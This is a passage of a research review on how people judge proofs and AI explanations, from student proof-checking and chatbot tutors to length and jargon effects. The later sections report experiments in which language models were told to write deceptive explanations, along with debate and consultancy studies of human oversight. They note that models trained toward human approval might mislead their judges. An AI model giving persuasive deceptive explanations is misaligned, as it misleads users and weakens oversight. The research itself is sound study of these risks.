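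The algebra is correct, and steps 2, 3 and 4 each follow from the step before. But the claim is false, since 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. Steps 1 to 4 prove that every multiple of 4 has a square that is a multiple of 4. Step 5 wrongly infers the converse, that every number whose square is a multiple of 4 is itself a multiple of 4. Selden and Selden quote a textbook exercise about odd numbers with the same flaw.

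Trying a few numbers quickly shows that this argument is wrong. That wouldn't help with the version about multiples of 3, because its claim is true. The reasoning is equally bad, but a reader has to notice that it assumes what it was meant to prove. Only two of Selden's eight students recognized that the fourth argument proved the reverse of the theorem, and they were also the only two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview. Another student still called the argument a proof at the end and said it was the easiest for her to understand, as one would expect from Nguyen's account of clarity.

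Most of the mistakes the students found were in single lines. In the argument full of algebra mistakes, one line contains four errors, but they don't affect whether the argument works, because the next line only repeats something the writer had already assumed. Most of the students spent a lot of time trying to understand that line and apparently didn't notice that it was irrelevant. One student read the argument for 15 minutes and then wrongly decided that it was a proof with a small slip in the notation.

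By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 judgments (81%) were correct. Some of this improvement came from no longer letting the students answer "unsure". If they had guessed in the nine cases where they were unsure at first, about 61% of their judgments would have been correct. Selden and Selden attribute the improvement mainly to further reflection, prompted by the interviewer, who was also the students' teacher. She asked questions such as where a particular symbol had come from. She never told them which arguments were proofs, but she knew the answers, and her well-timed questions were a considerable hint.

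### What novices and experts look at

Inglis and Alcock used cameras hidden in a computer screen to record where students and mathematicians looked as they read six arguments. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic.

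The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines almost 50% more often (79 times per argument, against 53), mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think they were checking whether each line followed from the one before. Whether a line follows often depends on an unstated reason, which researchers call a warrant. In the argument about multiples of 4, for example, step 5 would need the warrant that the statement proved in steps 1 to 4 also holds in reverse, and a reader who checks only the algebra never looks for that warrant.

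The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. As people read one argument about prime numbers, the researchers counted how often they looked from a line to the previous one and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times between lines that needed a warrant than between lines that didn't, while for students the difference was 5.0. But six pairs of lines needed a warrant and two did not. If these figures are totals, as they seem to be, people who looked back more often between all lines would also show a larger difference. Eye movements also can't show whether the students lacked the habit of looking for warrants or the knowledge to find them.

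Other research suggests that students know what a proof should be but have trouble judging one. *Mathematics Majors' Perceptions of Conviction, Validity, and Proof* (Weber, 2010) tested whether successful students misunderstood what a proof is. According to Inglis and Alcock's summary, few thought that a list of examples could be a proof, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. *Mathematics majors' perceptions of the admissibility of graphical inferences in proofs* (Zhen, Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 2015) found that most mathematics majors ruled out steps that rest on how a graph looks.

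Students sometimes reject a bad argument without finding what is wrong with it. *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (Weber, 2008) describes a study by Alcock and Weber in which six of 13 mathematics majors rejected a flawed proof, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. If the study had recorded only their verdicts, three times as many students would have appeared to find the flaw.

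People also describe their own checking inaccurately. Selden's students said they went through proofs step by step and checked that everything had support, but their first verdicts didn't match that description. Mathematicians whom Weber interviewed in 2008 said they skim a whole proof before checking the details, but the mathematicians at Loughborough took half their reading time on average to reach the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't.

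### Physics students and an early chatbot

Chatbot answers brought a new difficulty because they could be badly wrong and still well written. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein asked 102 first- and second-year physics students to rate answers to three questions. Each question had three answers from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and one correct answer written by the researchers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. Every real ChatGPT answer was wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the study is now useful for showing how students reacted to flawed answers.

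Each question was less familiar than the last. Most students had seen the first one, about a rolling object, as an exercise with a solution a few weeks earlier. The second applied what they had recently learned about waves. The third asked why scraps of paper in a glass of water gather in the middle of the bottom after someone stirs the water. (Friction slows the water near the bottom, so the higher pressure at the rim pushes that water inwards, carrying the scraps with it.) Answering the third question required students to combine several ideas in a way that was new to most of them.

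On the first two questions, the students rated the correct answer as the most scientifically accurate. On the third, they rated one of ChatGPT's answers just as highly. They saw little difference in the answers' language quality on any question, so it gave them little help in picking out the correct one. Students who thought they knew more about the question separated the correct answer from the flawed ones more widely in their ratings.

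The last result suggests that students' sense of how much they know is a rough guide to how far they can trust their own ratings. But the researchers didn't test students' knowledge, and instead asked them to estimate how many points they would have scored in an exam. The three questions also covered different topics and had different wrong answers, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the poor result on the third. Students could also compare four answers to each question, much as Lim's participants could compare six versions of the reasoning.

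### Tutors that make mistakes

Students using an AI tutor are trying to learn the material, and usually nobody has told them to look for errors. Li and several collaborators studied this situation with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. According to Stevens News, published by the Stevens Institute of Technology, they put the chatbot in a setting like the online course platform Coursera and programmed some errors into its answers. Participants could use reading materials and the internet. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots?* (2025) reports that most still struggled to detect the errors, and that undetected errors harmed their learning and their confidence in their own abilities.

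Weaker students probably miss more errors and would have learned less anyway, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the harm of missing one. The study used statistical methods for estimating causal effects, but its design was quasi-experimental, so the result depends partly on the assumptions behind those methods. Still, it makes sense that learners who missed an error did worse afterwards, since anyone who believes a false rule will probably use it again.

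Explanations from a chatbot can teach people well if an expert has removed the mistakes first. MindShift, an education news site, describes an experiment in which 274 adults solved mathematics problems, some with hints from ChatGPT's solutions after the researchers had removed the wrong solutions. People given these hints improved by 17% on a short test, compared with less than 12% for people given hints written by human tutors. In statistics, about 13% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong even after the researchers had used a method to reduce its errors. Unlike the learners in Li's experiment, these learners never had to find the mistakes themselves.

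Some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) sorted errors in AI feedback on statistics exams into two groups. The first included technical slips, such as marking €0.30 wrong because the expected answer was 30 cents. A student who knows the two are equal will be annoyed but not misled. The second consisted of wrong explanations in convincing language, which the researchers expect to mislead students without their noticing. The researchers did not measure what students noticed, but their expectation fits the results from Li's chatbot.

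Even young children can notice errors in a subject they know. Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5 at English primary schools do mathematics with a robot that ran on ChatGPT. Most pupils in every year group could tell the robot's correct responses from its incorrect ones. Like Lim's participants, the pupils could probably do at least some of the sums without help.

AI systems tend to make their mistakes on harder problems, where students need the most help. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), learners used an AI system for assignments in Python programming and game theory. It was highly accurate in Python but less accurate in game theory, especially on difficult problems, and at least one participant adopted a wrong answer. In a small user study, *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science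 Students* (2026) found that chatbot output could help or hinder students depending on the task.

Changing how the chatbot writes can make students more careful. *Supporting learners' use of imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots*, a related study from Stevens, found that learners detected logical fallacies better when the chatbot was less wordy, though they didn't consult other sources any more often. Learners also adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, but the effects on learning were mixed, and a warning on every answer can't help learners tell which ones are wrong.

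Studies with deliberate errors also make a student's doubts look more useful than they would be with a good AI tutor, which makes few errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. They found factual inaccuracies in only five, or about one in 720. One of the five gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. The tutors may have missed some errors, and a message that only asks a pupil to explain her working contains little that could be wrong. But if the figure is right, a pupil who caught every error and wrongly doubted 2% of the accurate messages would doubt about 214 messages in 10,000, and only about 14 of those would contain errors.

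A student who finds that most of her doubts are unfounded might reasonably stop checking. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a project that gave students practice with errors. Students wrote the instructions for their own chatbots. If the instructions were vague or contradictory, a program secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to make them false but equally fluent, and it stopped once the instructions improved. This shows students that fluent writing can be wrong, but it may also lead them to believe that a chatbot with good instructions doesn't make mistakes.

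### From the classroom to an unfamiliar field

An adult asking an AI about an unfamiliar field has fewer advantages than most of these students. Selden's undergraduates knew what a multiple of 3 was, had an hour to read four short arguments, and knew that some of them might be wrong. The patient choosing between two treatments doesn't know the basic facts, and nobody has told her to expect an error. She is most like Dahlkemper's students on the third question, except that she sees only one answer. But she has a stronger reason to get it right, and she can ask a doctor.

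She could learn to check an argument more as the mathematicians did, by stopping at each "so" or "therefore" and asking why the statement follows. In its fourth step, the chatbot wrote that the two groups were the same size, "so" the totals gave a fair comparison. Even without medical training, she might ask why equal size makes the comparison fair and what else could differ between the groups, which could lead her to consider how severe the cases were in each.

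Finding the answer is harder for the patient than for a mathematician, because she would have to find the study or ask someone who knows it. A reader who doubts a step in a proof can try to fill in the missing reason or look for a number that breaks the rule, using only a pencil.

Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that some mathematicians, too, sometimes become highly confident in a claim because of examples or the authority of its source, without working through a proof. Mathematicians usually have a better idea than novices of which sources to trust and which examples would seriously test a claim.

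## Experiments on length, detail and technical vocabulary

To test whether surface cues such as length, detail and technical vocabulary affect judgment, researchers show people the same answer or finding with different wording around it.

### Longer explanations of the same answers

Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

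The researchers also measured how confident the models were, using probabilities that users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each option before it chose one. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The last two columns show how well the models' confidence and people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

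| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Discrimination, model's confidence | Discrimination, people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right, but little of that information reached the people reading the explanations. People also thought the models were right more often than they were. This is partly because the researchers chose questions covering the whole range of the models' confidence, including many the models were unsure about. Someone with a sensible idea of how often a chatbot is usually right could therefore have overestimated the models' accuracy on these questions.

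The second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each length came in three versions, worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Each question appeared in all nine versions, shown to different people, so an answer was no more likely to be right when its explanation was long.

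People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But adding up to 115 words of explanation didn't measurably help them tell right answers from wrong ones, compared with having only the question, the answer, the stated certainty and their own knowledge. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favour no real difference by about four to one.

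It is harder to say how much length matters. The main text reports the effect as a Bayes factor of 25 for long against short explanations, which means the data are 25 times as likely if length makes a difference as if it doesn't. A small effect can produce a factor that large if there are enough data. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, extra lines of reasoning barely increased agreement with the AI, so the effect may not always be large.

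The explanations also differed in more than length and tone. In one physics question, a moving cart hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and the right answer is that the two then have the same velocity. The short, confident explanation includes the false claim that velocity is "conserved in collisions". Momentum is conserved, but the moving cart slows down. For the long explanation, GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure and made up a bad reason for doubt. It wrote that the carts may be moving in different directions, although they are stuck together. Some of the differences between versions may therefore come from the content of the explanations.

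These models are several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a study that repeated these experiments directly with current ones. The closest recent study also used an older model and didn't vary length. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700.

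### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people were much less confident in answers that expressed uncertainty, and this was true for all three models. Park and colleagues' participants also reported fewer errors when the tone was confident. But Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, so "I am sure" could accompany little more than a guess. This may be why people were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment.

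The researchers then reanalyzed the second experiment to see what would happen if the wording were accurate. They kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. They set the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence with an optimization procedure, and report that the exact boundaries made little difference. In the cases they kept, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and discrimination was better than with the default explanations.

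This improvement is weak evidence of how well people judge reasoning. The model's confidence was already a fairly good guide to whether its answers were correct, and people tend to believe expressions of certainty or doubt in its answers. If the wording reflects the model's confidence, people's confidence will too, even if they ignore the rest of the explanation. In Goldman's terms, they are relying on the speaker's word about its own reliability much more than on the argument.

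In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, and they tended to reject the model's weaker answers without finding better ones. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was right 39% of the time, compared with about 50% overall, and the participants were right 33% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this. Palod and colleagues mention a similar result for numerical confidence scores, which improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions.

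The participants weren't allowed to look up the trivia answers and had no expert to ask. An honest "I am not sure" would be more useful to the patient than to them, because the patient can ask a doctor.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested whether irrelevant science makes an explanation more satisfying. They asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, which is called the "curse of knowledge". A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding.

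Some versions included a claim that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This claim gives a rough location for some brain activity but doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an experiment with 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who liked good explanations less when neuroscience was added.

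The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer, so people might have been responding only to length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two by writing long and short versions both with and without neuroscience. They added length where needed with psychological wording that contributed nothing to the explanation. More than 300 students and online workers rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3.

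Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones on average. Including neuroscience raised ratings by 0.23 points and greater length raised them by 0.22, and the two effects were independent. If they add up, they would together offset 0.45 of the 0.71 points that an explanation loses by being circular. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so length alone would only weakly influence any one reader.

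In a second study, 255 people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. A third study, with 159 people, compared technical terms with plain references to the brain and found no difference in the ratings. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on jargon. Perhaps readers think anything about the brain must be closer to the real cause of behaviour.

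Väth and colleagues' own results are more mixed. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it). Results varied so much from year to year that the overall pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part.

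They then ran an online study with 430 people and all 18 of the original findings. As in 2008, people with less expertise gave higher ratings to explanations that included neuroscience. But the researchers found no evidence that neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones. The gap between good and bad explanations stays the same if both ratings rise equally, and narrows if only the bad ones rise.

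The 2015 choice experiment doesn't settle which of these happens. Its key result came from pairs in which only the bad explanation had the extra neuroscience. People could have chosen the same way even if the neuroscience made good and bad explanations more appealing by the same amount.

The basic effect is small but well established. According to Väth and colleagues, a 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found that the effect on laypeople was mild but highly significant. In the online study, even some people with years of academic experience in neuroscience or related fields gave circular explanations two or three points out of a possible three.

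### A meaningless equation

Readers may also be impressed by mathematics they can't assess. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees the summaries of two published papers, one on how a community of foragers shares food and the other on how a criminal record affects job applications. He picked one of the two at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither summary mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

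Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher, on average, they rated the summary with the equation.

| Field of participant's degree | Participants | Gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

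The gains in the last two rows are statistically significant. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation, but he didn't test this, and people who choose different subjects may differ in other ways. Even the mathematicians and scientists hardly marked the summary down for including a sentence that makes no sense.

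A chatbot could get a similar result with a true statement instead of nonsense. It could tell the patient that the difference between 67 and 82 recoveries is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.015, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the two groups had the same underlying chance of recovery. This would sound rigorous, but it doesn't address the real problem, which is that doctors gave treatment A to sicker patients.

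Technical language can also put readers off. Väth and colleagues cite research on science communication in which clear, simple information worked better than pompous language. An equation may impress people who expect one in a research summary, but it might annoy them in a chatbot's advice about a rash.

### Whether the reasons have to make sense

If readers only need to see something that looks like a reason, an empty reason should work as well as a real one. Some evidence from outside AI supports this. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, and others in which they preferred explanations that added only a name for the phenomenon. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that her skin is inflamed because she has dermatitis, but "dermatitis" just means inflamed skin.

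In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) tested how bad reasons from an AI affect people's judgments. They asked 300 people to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each statement and rated it again. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw an implausible reason, which was vague, supported the opposite conclusion or was about something else, such as cats when the statement was about humans. A third saw a plausible reason instead, written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which the researchers had asked to argue for both sides of every statement. The table gives averages over the ten statements, calculated from the published percentages.

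| Reason shown with the verdict | Moved towards the AI's verdict | Changed sides, or took one after having no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Implausible | 59.6% | 24.9% |
| Plausible | 68.8% | 35.2% |

A verdict with an implausible reason persuaded people about as much as a verdict with no reason, and one with a plausible reason persuaded them more. The researchers emphasize that the verdict alone accounted for most of the effect, and the table seems to support this. But no group rated the statements twice without seeing a verdict, so some people's ratings might have shifted in the same direction anyway.

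The content of the reasons still mattered. Before seeing the AI's verdicts, most people were right about three of the five statements the AI got wrong. After reading plausible reasons, the majority was wrong about all three. The majority changed on one statement with implausible reasons and on none with the verdict alone. When an AI is wrong, plausible reasons can therefore do more harm than implausible ones, at least to people who were right to begin with.

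Readers noticed the bad reasons. In their comments afterwards, 42% of those who had seen them complained about the quality of the advice. They may have discounted the reasons but still accepted the verdict.

### A shortcut or a fair sign?

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that longer and more detailed explanations raise people's confidence because readers process them shallowly and use length as a shortcut. They note a similar bias in peer review, where people find longer reviews more persuasive even if the extra text adds no information. Another possibility is that people are using a sensible rule that fails with chatbots. Length and detail are fair signs of knowledge in most human writing, because someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, but chatbots can easily produce detailed text about anything.

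Bayes' theorem shows how trusting detailed answers could work when people write them and fail when chatbots do. Suppose that 60% of people who know a subject give a detailed answer to a question about it, compared with 20% of people who don't. A detailed answer then triples the odds that the writer knows the subject. If a chatbot's answers are detailed 95% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, the detail doesn't change the odds that an answer is right.

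Researchers can measure whether length and detail are signs of knowledge in human writing. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to describe pictures on subjects such as basketball and famous authors, and tested their knowledge of each subject with 30 questions. Another 160 people read pairs of these descriptions and guessed which writer had scored higher.

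Length was a poor predictor of a writer's score. Its correlation with the score was only 0.10, and the researchers found no clear evidence of a real relationship. Specific detail was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. Writers who scored above 90% made about three times as many specific statements per description as those who scored below 50% (1.68 against 0.55). For example, a knowledgeable writer might name the author in a photograph instead of describing a man with glasses.

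Readers used this sign with some success, picking the more knowledgeable writer 65% of the time from one description each and 74% of the time from twelve. The researchers estimate that even someone who knew the writers' scores on half of the test questions could have predicted the better scorer on the other half only 79% of the time. Bower and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people accurately distinguished doctors' online medical advice from laypeople's, with longer words as a cue to expertise, so technical vocabulary can be a fair sign too.

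The rule can mislead readers when the details are false. Bower and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the readers' choices. In this model, each true detail adds 0.32 to the logarithm of the odds that a reader picks the writer, however much the reader knows. A false detail adds 0.32 − 0.36 × *k*, where *k* is the share of the test questions on the subject that the reader can answer. A reader who knows 90% of the answers gives a false detail almost no credit, while one who knows half gives it 0.14, a little under half the credit of a true one. False details were in fact roughly useless as a sign of the writer's knowledge. Crediting them rarely hurt readers in the experiment, because only about 14% of the specific statements were false.

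These results support the fair-sign view for detail, but not for length. The 2015 neuroscience experiment supports the shortcut view more directly, since people rated explanations higher when they were padded with words that gave no sign of a better explanation. But if any extra text were enough to persuade people, the implausible reason involving cats in the health study should have raised their confidence in the verdict, and it didn't. The extra words may have made the verdict more persuasive while the obvious nonsense cancelled the gain.

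Steyvers and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people use length because it has been informative in the past or only because it is easy to notice. The participants knew that an AI had written the text, but they could have been applying a habit learned from human writing. A better test would tell people after each question whether the AI had been right. If they were using length because it had been informative, they should gradually stop once they saw that it no longer was, whereas they might continue if they were using it only because it is easy to notice.

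It would also help to know whether chatbots' longer or more detailed answers are right more often in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately removed any link between length and accuracy to measure the effect of length alone. Outside the experiment, a reader who trusts length would do better if longer answers are right more often, and worse if models write more when they are more likely to be wrong.

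## Experiments with arguments written to persuade

In most of the experiments above, the AI's wrong answers were its own mistakes. Researchers can also tell a model to argue for an answer they know is wrong, as Kim's and Sergeeva's teams did with short explanations from ChatGPT. This tests how far reasoning alone can mislead people. It also lets researchers add a second adviser to argue for the other side.

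### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were deceptive, meaning that true headlines were labelled false or false ones true. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written by completing a sentence that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because".

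One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organization, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the deceptive explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the organization would launch a nationwide bus tour for an abortion campaign, with stops in cities such as Raleigh. A bus tour wouldn't show that anyone had announced an event with that name, but the detail makes the text sound like reporting.

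A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Explanations therefore made the AI more misleading, but most of the effect came from the verdict, as in Sergeeva's study of health claims. The estimates seem to compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback, so part of the added effect may come from honest explanations moving ratings closer to the truth.

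Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the difference may simply reflect the limits of the rating scale. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

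The researchers also sorted the explanations by their logic, counting one as valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's verdict was right. People rated a false headline 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation for it was invalid than when it was valid. This difference, about as much as explanations had added on average, suggests that some readers noticed when the reasons didn't support the verdict.

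The results for true headlines don't fit this interpretation. Deceptive explanations of true headlines argue that the headline is false, so readers who noticed bad logic should have believed the headline more when the explanation was invalid. Belief was instead 0.31 points lower, although this could easily be chance. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to believe. The study is therefore only modest evidence that people notice bad logic.

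After a deceptive explanation, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more than others did. Dahlkemper's physics students showed the opposite pattern, but neither study tested what people actually knew.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports larger totals of 1,192 people and 23,840 judgments. It includes the same 589 people, plus others who judged trivia statements. All the effects above come from the 2025 paper and concern only headlines. The trivia results need some caution because the 2024 version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and its example of a deceptive explanation correctly says that the box is bright orange.

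*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compared trust in sound and misleading explanations. Each of the 205 participants saw an AI's answers to 40 exam-style questions. Ten answers were right, with sound explanations, and 30 were wrong, with misleading ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

| What the trust rested on | Right answer, sound explanation | Wrong answer, misleading explanation |
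|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The reader's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they asked whether answers were well justified. But the comparison may understate how much explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers who spotted a mistake might well have said they relied on their own knowledge, which would leave mainly unnoticed mistakes in the first row. The researchers had also removed the least convincing explanations beforehand. They measured trust, so the ratings don't show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers.

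### One adviser or two

In a consultancy experiment, an adviser tries to persuade a judge who knows less that an assigned answer is right. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The judge isn't told when, but can usually ask questions. In a debate experiment, the judge hears two advisers argue for opposing answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

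Many of these experiments use questions about science-fiction stories that the advisers have read and the judge hasn't, so she can't rely on what she already knows. The advisers can show her short quotations from the story.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of how a round works. An alien ship has trapped several people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The two possible answers are delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters and delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

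In a consultancy, the judge hears only the adviser for the bounty hunters. The adviser quotes the ship's machine, which says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine and the inference isn't absurd. The judge could ask where the story mentions bounty hunters, but the adviser can avoid the question.

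In a debate, the opponent can reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quote the machine's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The judge hasn't read the story, so she can't confirm that bounty hunters never appear in it. But if they did, the first adviser could prove it by quoting the line. Instead, this adviser replies that the ship is a trap and that the masters are "likely bounty hunters from context clues", so the judge can reasonably conclude that there is no such line.

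The opponent has therefore helped her by supplying evidence that the first adviser left out and by letting her learn from the first adviser's failure to produce better evidence. The second kind of help is an example of what Goldman calls dialectical superiority.

Debate also makes the results easier to interpret. The judge has to choose between two answers, so she can't raise her score by agreeing with AI more often. Her accuracy mostly measures how well she tells correct answers from incorrect ones, and guessing gives 50%.

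### Results with stories

The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations that writers had picked for each answer, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. People did best with the story and quotations, less well when the arguments were added, and worst with the story alone.

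The writers in that experiment had argued without seeing each other's work. In the two-turn study, other writers added rebuttals, and 16 judges, chosen because they did well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. After reading both rounds, they chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that opposing arguments helped judges who could also look at the story and the best quotations from it.

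In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested judges who could not read the story. The judges saw only the advisers' arguments and the quotations the advisers chose to reveal, which software guaranteed were genuine. Nineteen people, most of them experienced debaters, took turns as advisers and judges. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story.

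When a human consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes judges made in consultancies, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can provide that evidence, but doesn't always do so. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had failed to use something important, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. The percentages for mistakes are based on only about two dozen mistakes in each format.

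Debate did not make judges more accurate when GPT-4 was the adviser. They were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at arguing for wrong answers, which judges accepted only 13% of the time, but they also accepted only 74% of its right ones. It often reused quotations and rarely addressed its opponent's points. Because GPT-4 seldom misled judges, an opponent had little to correct, so the result may reflect GPT-4's limitations more than those of debate.

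Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a stronger adviser, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to persuade. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no arguments. Letting judges ask questions during the debate didn't improve their accuracy.

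In experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. With consultants, however, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. Training a model to produce answers that people rate highly could create a similar problem, even if nobody tells the model to deceive.

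Even a consultant who was wrong half the time raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 78%, probably because the judges could rely on the quotations, which software marked as verified if they matched the text. Khan and colleagues say that without such a system, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The judges were also unusually well prepared, because the researchers trained 30 people and kept those who explained their judgments well and agreed most with the others.

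### Debates about the real world

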